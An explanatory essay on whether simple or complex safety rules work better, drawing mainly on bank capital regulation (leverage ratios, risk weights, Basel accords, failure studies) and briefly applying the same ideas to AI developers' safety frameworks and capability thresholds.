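# Simple and complex safety rules in banking and AI governance

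## What makes a safety rule simple or complex

Governments, industry bodies and companies write safety rules to keep dangerous activities within tolerable limits. Some rules fit on a page and anyone with a few figures can check them, while others fill volumes and set different requirements for each organisation they cover. Bank regulators have used both kinds since the 1980s, sometimes on the same banks at the same time, so much of the evidence on which kind prevents more harm comes from banking. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and the governments that oversee them now face a similar choice, but the dangers are newer and there is a much shorter record to learn from.

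A simple control is a safety rule that an outsider can check from a few observable facts, with few exceptions or branches. An elaborate framework is a set of rules with many conditions, estimates, procedures and documents that vary with the case. Most rulebooks contain some of each.

### One bank, two ratios

A bank lends out money that mostly belongs to other people. Bank capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses first. If borrowers fail to repay, depositors, other lenders or taxpayers lose money only when the losses exceed the bank's capital. Regulators therefore set a minimum for capital, but they disagree about how to calculate it.

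The simple way to set a minimum for bank capital is a leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, with all assets counted equally. A regulator sets the minimum ratio, say 5%, and two figures from a bank's accounts show whether the bank meets it.

The complex method starts from the fact that some assets are much safer than others. Each asset gets a risk weight, the percentage of its value that counts when a bank calculates its required capital. In the most basic version, the regulator sets the weights in a short list. Under the internal-model approach, the bank makes its own estimates of how often borrowers default and how much it loses when they do, and a formula converts these estimates into weights.

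A hypothetical bank has 5 of capital and 100 of assets, half in mortgages and half in company loans. Mortgages have a risk weight of 35% and company loans 100%, so the bank's risk-weighted assets are 17.5 plus 50, or 67.5. The mortgage weight then falls to 10%.

| | Mortgages at 35% | Mortgages at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 5 | 5 |
| Total assets | 100 | 100 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 67.5 | 55 |
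| Risk-weighted ratio | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| Leverage ratio | 5% | 5% |

The bank owns the same loans in both columns, and a 5% fall in their value would wipe out its capital of 5. But if the regulator requires a risk-weighted ratio of 8%, the bank needs 5.4 of capital in the first column, which puts it in breach, and only 4.4 in the second. In the second column, it could pay 0.6 to its owners and still comply, which would lower its leverage ratio to about 4.4%.

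The lower weight is justified if the mortgages really are that safe, because the old weight made the bank hold capital against unlikely losses. But if the bank shaved its estimates to get the lower number, it was gaming the rule, which means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Banks can game the leverage ratio in a different way, by selling safe assets and buying risky ones, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

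### From Basel I to Basel III

The international version of these rules comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors now drawn from 28 jurisdictions. Its first accord, Basel I (1988), set the minimum at 8% of risk-weighted assets. It had only five risk weights, and a banker could do the sums with pad and pen, as two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros, recalled in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012). The Committee later explained in *The regulatory framework* (2013) that it had chosen weights over a leverage ratio partly to avoid deterring banks from holding low-risk assets. A 1996 amendment allowed banks to use their own models for losses on traded assets. Basel II (2004) extended that permission to ordinary lending and added two further "pillars", review by supervisors and public disclosure. Basel III followed the financial crisis of 2007–09; the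 Committee agreed its core in 2010 and finished it in 2017. It demands more capital of better quality, adds requirements for ready cash, and puts a leverage ratio alongside the risk-weighted one. It also has an output floor, which stops the requirement for a bank using its own models from falling below a set percentage of what the regulator's weights would produce, according to *Overview of Basel III and related post-crisis reforms* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Committee's host.

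Basel III added a simple control to an elaborate framework. It also made the rules stricter and covered more risks at the same time, so it is a poor test of how complexity affects safety.

### Strictness, scope and principles

A rule's strictness is how much it requires, which is separate from how complex it is. A leverage ratio of 15% is as easy to check as one of 3%, but it requires five times as much capital. The Basel Committee separated strictness from complexity in 2012, when it asked a task force for ways to simplify its framework "without materially altering its underlying objective or strength". Public argument often confuses the two. In *BOE made ‘capital mistake’ in easing bank rules, former officials say* (2026), Gerace reported that two former Bank of England officials, John Vickers and David Aikman, had criticized the Bank for cutting the amount of capital banks need to get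 through a crisis, a mistake a regulator can make with either a simple or a complex rule.

Financial rules can grow more complex even during deregulation. *Regulatory complexity and the quest for robust regulation* (Gai, Kemp and colleagues, 2019), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, covers US financial deregulation from the late 1970s to the early 2000s. Over roughly the second half of that period, according to the report, capital requirements grew steadily more complex.

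A reform can simplify a rule and loosen it at the same time. Under the 8% rule, with mortgages at 35%, the bank in the table must hold 5.4 of capital. If a regulator replaces the risk weights with a leverage ratio of 3%, the rule becomes far simpler, but the bank has to hold only 3. If more banks then fail, nobody can tell whether the simplicity or the 2.4 reduction in capital caused the failures. With a leverage ratio of 10%, fewer banks might fail because they hold more capital, and people could wrongly credit the rule's simplicity.

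A fairer test would set the leverage ratio at 5.4%, so that this bank needs the same capital as before. Other banks' requirements would still change. A bank with only 100 of mortgages needed 2.8 under the risk weights, and one with only 100 of company loans needed 8, but both would now need 5.4. Any switch from graded weights to a flat ratio tightens the rule for some banks and loosens it for others. Studies can therefore hold strictness constant only on average, and examine which banks' requirements rose or fell.

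A simple rule can still be matched to risk, meaning that it is stricter where the possible harm is greater. This can take very little text. Basel I did it with five risk weights. The final version of Basel III requires a higher leverage ratio from the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy.

Scope is the range of dangers and activities that a rule covers, and it accounts for some of what people dislike about long rulebooks. Brookes, Everitt and Vo (2022), all Bank of England staff, found that Basel III has more than twice as many words as Basel II, and they attribute this to the wider set of risks it covers. Better drafting alone could not cut the text back to its old length. Gai and colleagues borrow a distinction from software engineering between essential complexity, which comes with the problem, and accidental complexity, which comes from choices the drafters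 could have made differently. They add that financial regulators, unlike programmers, can change the problem itself, because their rules shape what banks do.

A broad principle can be shorter than a specific rule without being simpler. "A bank must hold adequate capital" is six words long, but it fails the Basel Committee's test of simplicity, which requires a standard to be precise and unambiguous. Two supervisors could apply that sentence to the same bank and reach opposite verdicts. Brookes and colleagues scored each part of Basel III for vague words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". The chapter of core principles for supervisors contained almost no figures and scored 0.54, against 0.11 for the chapter on risk-based capital requirements. Principles like these leave more work to whoever has to interpret them. Gai and colleagues suggest that principles may still cope better with surprises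 than very detailed rules do. That may be right, but it is an argument for using judgement, and a simple rule such as a leverage ratio leaves hardly any room for it.

### Ways to measure complexity

Complexity is usually measured in pages. Haldane and Madouros counted 30 for Basel I, 347 for Basel II and 616 for Basel III, though they note that the 616 include Basel II and an interim package, Basel II.5. Gai and colleagues counted 1,868 pages in the consolidated text as of 2019. National laws add more pages. The United States implemented Basel I in 18 pages and Britain in 13, but both used more than 1,000 for Basel III. Amadxarif, Brookes and colleagues counted words instead, and found that UK banking rules grew from almost 400,000 words to over 720,000 with the Basel III reforms.

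The best-known comparison is between the main American laws passed after the crash of 1929 and the crisis of 2007–09. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 has 37 pages, while the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has 848. Dodd-Frank also called for almost 400 further detailed rules. By July 2012, agencies had finished about a third of them, and those rules alone filled 8,843 pages.

These counts prove little beyond growth. A long text can be repetitive and easy to apply, as Gai and colleagues note, and a short one can be ambiguous, conflict with other rules or be unworkable. For example, *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) cites a statutory provision in Utah that the state's supreme court found "entirely inoperable" because its commands contradicted each other. The most direct evidence against page counts comes from a survey in which European banks told their regulator which rules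 cost them most. Jean-Edouard Colliard, one of the economists who analysed the answers, reports in HEC Paris' *Why Longer Regulations Aren’t Necessarily More Complex* that the number of separate rules accounted for 89% of the differences in cost, and length for almost none. This finding concerns the burden on banks and doesn't show whether the costly rules made them safer.

A second measure counts conditions, the "ifs", "unlesses" and "excepts" that make a reader keep several cases in mind. Its result is awkward for supporters of the leverage ratio. Brookes and colleagues scored each of the Basel III standards, two of which roughly cover the two rules in the worked example.

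| Basel III standard | Leverage ratio | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,653 | 88,639 |
| Conditional expressions per sentence | 0.365 | 0.249 |
| Years of education needed to read it | 22.5 | 18.8 |

The plain control is harder to read, sentence by sentence, than the credit risk standard, probably because it has to define "total assets", and Basel III includes exposures that do not appear on a bank's balance sheet. But density can mislead, because the credit risk standard is more than eleven times as long. Unless its sentences are also far longer, it contains several times as many conditions in all.

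The number of cross-references is a third measure. A rule that refers to four others is harder to apply than one that stands alone. Brookes and colleagues mapped 827 units of text and 1,855 references in Basel II, against 3,411 units and 5,772 references in Basel III. Although Basel III is larger, its readers need to follow fewer links on average to understand a given rule. Some of this difference may arise because the units are paragraphs in one accord and "subparts" in the other.

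All three measures count only the text of the rules, which is probably their most important limitation for safety. Bank Underground's *The language of rules* (2020), an earlier post on the Bank of England's staff blog, states that its definition leaves out the parameters that banks need to estimate. A sentence allowing a bank to estimate its own default rates adds a few words to the rulebook but thousands of numbers to the calculation. Basel I had five weights, whereas Haldane and Madouros's rough guess is that a large bank might rely on thousands or tens of thousands of estimated and calibrated parameters for its loans, and several million with its trading operations included.

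Counting estimated inputs also has limits. Computers can do the arithmetic easily, and a thousand estimates from good data may be more reliable than one from bad data. But the data are often scarce. According to Haldane and Madouros, a typical credit model draws on 20 to 30 years of history, which is barely one crisis cycle. With so little data, a model is more likely to overfit, meaning that it fits past data so closely that it predicts new cases worse. Such a model also treats the future as measurable risk, when it may involve uncertainty, where the possible outcomes or their probabilities are unknown.

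The last approach counts the steps to a decision. Colliard and Georg (2023), in *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*, treat a regulation as an algorithm that takes in facts about a bank and returns an action. For example, one line of Basel I, written as code, roughly assigns a weight of 20% if the asset is a claim, the issuer is a bank, and the bank's country belongs to the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries). This lets them count the rule's logical tests, its binding commands and the distinct things it refers to. They also separate three sources of difficulty. A rule may be meant to do many different things (problem complexity), it may be hard to read (psychological complexity), or it may be laborious to apply to a particular bank (computational complexity). The third varies from bank to bank, because a law that exempts small banks from most of its provisions can be laborious to apply to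 a large bank but trivial to apply to a small one.

When Colliard and Georg had people apply randomly generated rules of the Basel I type, only the two measures of problem complexity predicted errors and delays better than length did. Step counts still leave out what each step demands. Counting commands reveals little about strictness, because a "shall" that takes a bank an afternoon counts the same as one that costs it a billion.

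The measures give different results because they capture different things. Estimated inputs and steps are the relevant measures of whether an outsider can check compliance. By those measures, the leverage ratio is simple, however it is worded, and the internal-model approach is complex.

### The same terms in AI

Several AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have each published an AI safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, at which stronger safeguards are meant to apply. Like risk weights, capability thresholds are an attempt to match the rule to the risk. To show that its safeguards are good enough, a developer may write a safety case, which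 is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

As in the internal-model approach, much of the complexity here comes from the estimates. The developer has to design tests for dangerous abilities, run them and judge what the results mean, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. A simple rule for the same danger might forbid releasing any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation until an outside body has inspected it. That would be easier to check, but it would treat harmless and dangerous large models alike. It could also be strict or lax, depending on the computation limit and what the inspectors can refuse.

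### False assurance

False assurance is confidence in safety that exceeds what the controls deliver. Researchers can in principle measure it by asking supervisors how likely a bank that meets all its requirements is to fail within five years, then comparing their answer with the share of such banks that do fail. If supervisors say 1% and 6% fail, the gap is five percentage points. If they had said 6%, there would be no false assurance, though the controls might still be bad.

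According to Gai and colleagues, complex rules widen this gap by giving regulators a "false sense of safety". They liken this to the illusion of control, the psychologist Ellen Langer's term for people's belief that they can influence chance outcomes. The mechanism is plausible, but the analogy doesn't show how large the gap is. There is a hint of its size in the Basel Committee's history of its own work. According to that history, many people lost faith in banks' reported risk-weighted ratios at the peak of the crisis, so they had presumably trusted the ratios more before. It is harder to say how much of that earlier trust was unwarranted, because confidence can also fall too far in a panic.

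The Basel Committee's 2013 paper describes two kinds of risk sensitivity. A rule is risk-sensitive in design if it draws fine distinctions between assets, and risk-sensitive in outcome if it can separate sound banks from those that are likely to fail. The first is visible when the rule is published, but the second shows only later, so people who infer the second from the first are more confident than the evidence justifies. In the worked example, the risk-weighted ratio rose from 7.4% to 9.1% although the bank's capital did not change. The increase justified more confidence in the bank only if the mortgages were as safe as the new risk weight implied, which only a record of losses can show.

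A simple control can mislead in the same way. A bank full of government bonds and a bank full of speculative loans can both have a leverage ratio of 5%, and a supervisor who is equally reassured about both has false assurance about the riskier one. In AI, the harder part is measuring actual control. Developers can't wait to count catastrophes, so they have to try to defeat their own safeguards and count how many attempts succeed.

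## Arguments for and against detailed rules

When regulators know how much harm each activity does, detailed rules let them restrict the most harmful activities most tightly. If they are guessing, they will write their guesses into the rule, and the detail will make those guesses look like knowledge. Much of the theoretical argument about complexity is over how often regulators are guessing and how the firms they regulate respond.

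### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. A gambler who bets on a fair die faces risk, because each of the six outcomes has a known probability. A bank that makes a new kind of loan faces uncertainty, because nobody has seen how those borrowers behave in a slump.

In *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty, and systemic risk*, Trapanese (2022) of the Bank of Italy traces today's financial rulebooks to theories of decision-making under risk, which assume that people can list every possible future, attach a probability to each and gather information at almost no cost. Under those assumptions, more information always improves a decision, so a rule that uses more of it should work better. Trapanese objects that nobody can work out the odds of a financial crisis in advance, because crises are rare and have many causes acting at once, and he recommends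 simplifying the rules.

Simple rules based on past experience can also fail if the future differs from the past in ways nobody can describe. Anyone who favours simple rules therefore has to explain why ignorance of the future does more damage to detailed ones, and the usual explanation is statistical.

### Why a detailed rule can predict worse

Suppose a regulator wants to predict the loss *y* on a loan from some facts about it, *x*. The loss equals a true average, *f(x)*, plus random variation with variance σ². The regulator estimates *f* from past data, and its estimate, *f̂*, would have come out differently with different data. Averaged over all the data it might have had, and over the random variation in new losses, its squared error is:

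$$E[(y-\hat f(x))^2] = \underbrace{(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x))^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{E[(\hat f(x)-E[\hat f(x)])^2]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the estimates from many samples, often because the rule ignores something that matters. Variance is how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. Noise is the randomness that no rule can remove. Adding detail to a rule usually lowers bias and raises variance, and the rule overfits when the variance rises by more than the squared bias falls.

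A made-up example shows the trade-off. A regulator sets a charge for expected losses on two classes of loan. The true average loss is 1% a year in one class and 3% in the other, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in each. The regulator can estimate a separate charge for each class, or pool the records and charge both the same. The pooled charge is on average one point too high for the safer class and one point too low for the riskier one, so its squared bias is 1. But it uses twice as much data, which halves its variance. The table gives the squared error of each method, excluding noise, which would add 16 to every figure.

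| Years of data | Separate charges | One pooled charge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

With five years of data, the pooled charge predicts better than the separate charges, even though it ignores a real difference between the classes, but with twenty years it predicts worse. If the true loss rates were closer together, at 1.5% and 2.5%, the separate charges would need 32 years of data to predict as well as the pooled charge. These calculations assume that losses in different years and classes are independent. Real loan losses cluster in crises, so a regulator learns less from twenty calendar years than the table implies. This makes Haldane and Madouros's point that credit models often use data from barely one crisis cycle more important.

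Investors face the same problem when they decide how to divide their money. In textbook portfolio theory, they estimate each asset's expected return, its variance and how it moves with every other asset, then calculate the best mix. This requires 350 estimates for 25 assets, while splitting the money equally requires none. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data and found that none consistently beat the equal split, even though several were designed to reduce estimation error. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they calculated that the basic optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

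That calculation assumes that returns follow the same pattern for all 250 years, so the equal split beats the optimiser even when risk is measurable. This strengthens the case for simplicity in one way, because the case doesn't depend on the future being unknowable. But banks, unlike shares, respond to the formula applied to them, and an equal split gives them something to exploit, as the argument about blunt rules below explains.

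Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, applied the error decomposition to heuristics, which are decision methods that deliberately ignore some of the information. One of them, "take-the-best", can be used to guess which of two German cities is larger. It checks clues, such as whether a city is a state capital, in order of how reliable each is on its own, and decides on the first clue that separates the two cities. Gigerenzer and Brighton found that it often predicted new cases better than methods that weighed all the clues, which they attributed to lower variance. They don't claim that it always predicts better. A heuristic works well only in environments that suit it, and a regulator may not know in advance whether its own environment does.

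In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) applied the idea to banks and found that simple methods can sometimes beat complex ones at calculating capital requirements, especially when data are limited or when extreme losses are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The theory doesn't support a stronger claim, because the decomposition implies that there is a best level of detail, which rises with the amount of good data. Whether bank regulators are above or below that level has to be tested empirically, as Haldane and Madouros and others have done using real bank failures.

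### Gaming, control and accountability

When a rule treats two cases differently, firms have a reason to arrange their business to fall under the cheaper one. Gai and colleagues argue that complex frameworks therefore offer more chances for gaming, and more reason to move business to firms that the rules don't cover. Before the crisis of 2007–09, for example, banks sold loans to special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that held the loans off the banks' books, and Gai and colleagues suggest they may have done so partly to save capital. *Simple rules for a complex regulatory world*, an essay on financial regulation, makes the stronger claim that simple rules are essential, because complexity leads to this kind of avoidance and to mistakes by regulators that increase risk.

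The number of loopholes in a rule is a poor guide to how much damage they do. A leverage ratio has one obvious but very large loophole, which is that banks can swap safe assets for risky ones. More detail can also close loopholes. In tax law, people devise complicated schemes to get round simple commands, and a more complex law that blocked the schemes could leave everyone spending less. I expect gaming to be worst where a rule relies on the regulated firm's own estimates, as the internal-model approach does, and less severe where the detail concerns facts that an outsider can check.

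Trapanese adds that firms adapt to both simple and complex rules, so relationships in past data can stop holding once a rule depends on them.

Gai and colleagues worry that complex rules will overburden supervisors, who will then tick boxes instead of making their own assessment of a bank. They also worry that specialists in narrow parts of the rulebook will lose sight of the whole system. The lawyers, accountants and risk managers who understand the rules have a reason to keep them complicated, because complexity keeps their skills scarce. The resulting activity and completed paperwork would add to the illusion of control.

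Complex rules also weaken accountability. If several agencies share a dozen tools, the public can't easily tell whose decision led to a bank's collapse. With a single leverage ratio, people can at least ask who set it at 3% and why. But some of this confusion comes from the number of agencies and would remain under simpler rules. Closing down a failing bank in the euro area can involve the European Central Bank, national authorities, the European Commission and the Single Resolution Board, even if the rule they apply is short.

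### Capture by sophisticated argument

Regulatory capture is the process by which regulated firms bend a regulator to their own interests. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) presents a model in which this happens without the bribes or promises of well-paid jobs usually associated with it, because the regulator is embarrassed to admit that he doesn't understand a bank's arguments.

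In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, a bank is either good or bad, and only the bank knows which. The regulator wants to tighten the rules for bad banks and leave good ones alone. A bank can search for an argument against tighter rules, but each attempt costs money and may produce an argument for them instead. In the numerical example, an attempt has an 80% chance of producing an argument against tighter rules if the bank is good, and a 20% chance if it is bad. A bad bank can find such an argument if it keeps trying, but it will usually have to pay for more attempts, so presenting one is some evidence that the bank is good.

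Arguments also differ in complexity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank in the example can handle arguments up to 0.7. Half of all banks are good, and the regulator will relent only if the chance that this bank is good reaches 60%. A regulator who understands every argument rejects those below about 0.43. If he accepted easier ones, bad banks would find them too easily, and hearing one would not raise the chance that the bank is good to 60%.

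Hakenes and Schnabel then add regulators who can follow only arguments with a complexity of up to 0.5. Admitting that he doesn't understand an argument would hurt such a regulator's reputation and future salary, so he approves it. A bank can therefore win his approval with a red ball, an argument that actually supports tighter rules, if it is too complex for him to follow. An expert would notice that the argument supports tighter rules. As banks become more sophisticated, the share of good banks among those that the weaker regulator lets off falls from 60% towards 50%, the share he would get by choosing at random.

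The result depends heavily on the career motive. When Hakenes and Schnabel remove it, the weaker regulator admits his limits, asks for simpler arguments and makes decisions as good as the expert's. Simpler rules are therefore only one of the remedies they discuss. Governments could also close the gap in skill and pay between regulators and bankers, or shield regulators from career pressure. The model's numbers are illustrative rather than estimated from real agencies, and its regulator hears only one argument and has no colleagues to consult. The model still helps explain how false assurance could arise among intelligent people who all act rationally.

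### Blunt rules reward risk

The main argument for detailed rules is that simple ones can give banks a reason to take more risk. If a rule requires the same capital for a safe loan and a risky one, and the risky one pays more, the bank earns more on its capital by choosing the risky one.

After funding costs and expected losses, a bank might earn 0.8 a year on 100 of mortgages and 1.5 on 100 of company loans. Under the worked example's leverage ratio of 5.4%, each needs 5.4 of capital, so mortgages return about 15% on that capital and company loans about 28%. Under the original risk weights, the mortgages need 2.8 and the company loans 8. Mortgages then return about 29% and company loans about 19%, so the bank now prefers mortgages.

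Gai and colleagues report that this reasoning lay behind the move to finer risk weights, and they cite two models that support it. Kim and Santomero (1988) showed that a bank under a uniform capital ratio can respond by choosing riskier assets, so the ratio may not make it less likely to fail. Rochet (1992) also argued for weights tied to risk, but found that if banks care only about their market value, capital rules generally can't stop them from choosing very risky portfolios, whatever the weights.

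Both models imply that regulators should use the right risk weights, which assumes that someone knows them. A graded rule with wrong weights has the same fault as a flat one, because banks will buy more of the assets whose risk the rule understates. Everyone can see what a flat ratio ignores, but an error in a risk weight may stay hidden until losses occur. How far banks have actually shifted towards risk under leverage limits is an empirical question.

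### When finer distinctions repay their cost

In *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (1995), Kaplow asked when a more detailed law is worth the trouble of learning and applying it. His later *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) explains the reasoning without algebra and is the source of the point about tax schemes above.

An invented example follows his logic. Each factory's waste is equally likely to cause harm of 20 or 80. A factory must spend 5 to learn the rules and test which kind of waste it has. A simple rule sets the fine for every release at 50, the average harm, while a detailed rule sets it at the actual harm, 20 or 80.

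Under the simple rule, a factory releases its waste if that is worth more than 50 to it. Under the detailed rule, a factory that would gain less than 30 holds its waste back without testing, and one that would gain more than 70 releases it without testing. Factories in between pay for the test, then release mild waste and hold back harmful waste. If the gains range evenly from 0 to 100, the detailed rule leaves society better off by an average of 2 per factory, after paying for the tests. The detail is therefore worth having if it adds less than 2 per factory to the cost of writing and enforcing the rule. If learning and testing cost 15 or more, no factory would do either, and the detail would achieve nothing.

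Kaplow finds that detailed rules are generally better when harm varies widely and information is easy to get. In the loan example, separate charges similarly worked better when the classes differed a lot and data were plentiful, though for a different reason.

Some of Kaplow's conclusions go against common complaints about red tape. High compliance costs don't prove a rule is too detailed, because they may mean many firms are learning something that improves their behaviour. Widespread ignorance of a rule may not matter either. Most drivers will never read detailed rules on routes for hazardous cargo, but hauliers who carry such cargo every week will. The review essay *Complexity and Simplicity in Law* similarly argues that complexity has no fixed relationship to costs or benefits, and adds that complexity often comes from compromises between competing interests.

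The case for detailed rules is weaker when it comes to enforcement. A factory tests its waste only when the result might change what it does, but an enforcement agency has to distinguish the two kinds of waste even when the distinction didn't affect the factory's behavior. Letting firms report their own category can save money if they know much more than the agency. Kaplow warns, however, that some firms will then collect information only to decide what to report. Banks that estimate their own risk weights raise a similar concern.

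The example also assumes that the regulator knows which waste is harmful and which is mild. Suppose it confuses the two and fines the harmful kind 20 and the mild kind 80. The factories that test will then release the waste they should hold back, and society will lose an average of 10 per factory compared with the simple rule. A regulator that sets its fines as if it were certain would need to be right more than five times in six for the detailed rule to do better on average than the simple one, even if drafting and enforcement cost nothing. This threshold would change with other numbers, but factories' compliance makes a detailed rule useful when it is correct and harmful when it is mistaken.

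### What software changes

Computers have weakened the objection that complex rules cost too much to apply. Gai and colleagues note that working out a large bank's capital requirement by hand would take many people many days. *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* (2010) makes the same point about tax-return software, which would now let a legislature set hundreds of different tax rates if it wanted to. The article leaves open whether this is desirable. In the factory example, if software cut the cost of learning and testing from 5 to 3, the average gain from the detailed rule would rise from 2 to about 2.9.

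The savings are largest for rules that leave little to interpret. Chaudhri and colleagues think that rules written as computer code suit precise, measurable requirements, such as checking payments against a sanctions list. They caution that applying such tools blindly may entrench inefficient rules, because people push less to reform a rule that is cheap to follow.

Software helps much less with uncertainty. A computer can apply an overfitted risk weight quickly, but the weight will be just as wrong. Software also doesn't stop firms from gaming the rules, since they can use it too, and a program that finds the applicable rule can probably find the cheapest way to comply with it. Faster calculation may even add to false assurance if people mistake a quick, exact answer for a reliable one.

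### How closely a simple control can match risk

Supporters of simple controls usually want them to be stricter where the risk is higher. But matching controls more closely to risk takes more measurement and estimation, which makes it harder to keep them simple.

More detailed capital rules can match the real risk of a loan more closely, but they depend on someone's judgment of the borrower. Gai and colleagues set out the Basel rules for a €100 loan to a company. Basel I required €8 of capital whoever the company was, so no one had to assess the borrower. Basel II's standard method relied on a rating agency's opinion and required between €1.60 and €12 depending on the company's credit rating, or €8 if it had none. The internal-model approach had no set figure and relied on the bank's own opinion of the borrower.

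A regulator can ease the tension between simple and detailed rules by basing strictness on the size of the possible harm, which is often visible, and not on its probability. For example, a bank's total assets appear in its accounts, so a minimum leverage ratio that rises with them in two or three steps is still a simple rule.

Size-based levels will match risk only roughly, because firms will gather just below each step and some dangers have little to do with size. Gai and colleagues give the example of Spanish savings banks, where weaknesses built up in many small institutions at once. More steps would make the jumps between levels smaller, but each would need its own justification and would give firms another boundary to game. As a rough guide, the error decomposition suggests that a step is worth adding only if the difference in harm is large compared with the likely mistakes in sorting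 firms into levels.

### Robust rules instead of simple ones

Gai and colleagues, writing as scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, argue for robust rules, which keep working in unexpected conditions even if they are not the ideal response to any one of them. They think very simple rules are too blunt to protect a whole financial system and very complex ones fit past dangers too closely. Under their approach, a regulator would keep a few basic tools and adjust them as the system changes. They offer seven principles for designing robust rules.

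| Principle | What it asks of regulators |
|---|---|
| Adaptability | Change rules as finance changes, and remove obsolete ones |
| Diversity | Preserve different kinds of institution, so that some survive when others fail |
| Proportionality | Keep the burden in line with the problem |
| Resolvability | Let failing firms close without wider damage |
| Systemic perspective | Protect essential services, not particular firms |
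| Information availability | Collect timely data that reveal weak points |
| Non-regulatory discipline | Use markets, good governance and ethics alongside rules |

These principles are hard to disagree with, which is a reason to doubt how much they help a regulator decide. Suppose a regulator is considering whether to free small banks from risk weights and apply only a leverage ratio. Proportionality favours the change because it would cut the banks' costs. Diversity could favour it if it helped small banks survive, or count against it if a flat ratio pushed them all into the same risky loans. A systemic perspective is a reason for caution, because many small banks can fail together. The advisers don't rank the principles, so two regulators could apply them all and reach opposite decisions.

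Parts of the scheme are more practical. Under adaptability, the advisers recommend sunset clauses, which end a rule after a set number of years unless evidence shows that it is worth keeping. Legislators could write such clauses now, but a clause could end a good rule against rare disasters after a decade without one, before the rule's benefit appeared in the data. Resolvability seems the most valuable of the seven, because a regulator that can close a failed bank safely doesn't need to predict as accurately which bank will fail. But even here, the "living wills" in which large American banks describe how they could be wound up began as a simple idea and became long, complex documents.

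Gai and colleagues acknowledge that they make no concrete proposals, and they say that robust regulation will probably need more discretion for supervisors. But Isabel Schnabel, a co-author of the advisers' report, had warned in her earlier capture model with Hakenes that wider discretion could make capture worse, especially where regulators are less sophisticated than the banks. Trapanese takes a similar middle position and admits that the real challenge is to define which complexity is unnecessary. The seven principles don't define this, and they work better as a list of things to check before adopting a rule than as a way to choose between rules.

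### What each argument predicts

The arguments lead to different predictions, so evidence can help decide between them. The predictions below apply to simple and detailed rules that are equally strict on average.

| Argument | What we should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Detail overfits | Detailed measures explain past failures better but predict new ones worse, above all when data are scarce |
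| Detail invites gaming | Firms report lower risk once the rule rewards it, but their losses don't fall to match |
| Detail creates an illusion of control | Confidence rises with the length of a framework, while results don't improve |
| Detail dilutes accountability | After a failure, investigators struggle to identify who was responsible |
| Sophisticated firms capture regulators | Supervisors are most lenient, and wrong most often, where firms' experts outmatch them |
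| Blunt rules reward risk | Firms that a flat limit constrains move towards riskier activities |
| Fine distinctions repay their cost | Firms with the most at stake learn the details and behave better, especially where harm varies widely |
| Software makes detail affordable | Compliance costs fall, but prediction errors and gaming remain |
| Robust rules do best | Frameworks with a few adjustable tools cope better with new kinds of crisis than very simple or very detailed ones |

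## Simple and complex predictors of bank failure compared

If detail makes a rule overfit, a simple measure of a bank's strength should predict failure at least as well as a complex one. Economists can test this by taking the figures that banks published before a crisis and checking which of them would have distinguished the banks that failed from those that survived.

### The largest banks before the crisis of 2007–09

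Haldane and Madouros ran the best-known of these tests on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. They counted 37 as failures because the authorities had wound them up or stepped in to support them. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. The difference in risk-weighted ratios was not statistically significant.

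They also used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each predictor. An extra percentage point on the leverage ratio was associated with about 30% lower odds of failure. For the risk-weighted ratio, the figure was about 15%, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. A typical large bank's leverage ratio was about half its risk-weighted ratio, so one point on the leverage ratio is comparable to two points on the risk-weighted ratio, which were associated with about 27% lower odds. The leverage ratio's advantage was mainly that it was a more reliable signal. When both ratios were in the same regression, the risk-weighted ratio added almost nothing.

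This result hardly tests internal models, though people often cite it against them. Aikman and colleagues, who later ran a comparison on a similar set of banks, note that the ratios reported for the end of 2006 still followed Basel I. A committee had chosen Basel I's few loan weights without estimating them from data, so the weights could have been wrong or gamed, but not overfitted. Bad weights or gaming is therefore the more likely explanation for this result, although the blogger Kwak took the speech to show that gaming was a lesser problem than models too complex for their data.

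### Thousands of smaller banks

Haldane and Madouros found the opposite among about 8,500 insured American banks, most of them small, of which 442 had failed since 2007. In this sample, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio on its own did not. When both were included in the same regression, a higher leverage ratio was associated with more failures.

Arithmetic explains this counterintuitive result. Suppose two banks both have a risk-weighted ratio of 10%, but one has a leverage ratio of 5% and the other 8%. Risk-weighted assets are then half of total assets at the first bank and 80% at the second, so the second has a riskier mix of assets. In the regression, such assets appear to have been more dangerous than their higher weights reflected.

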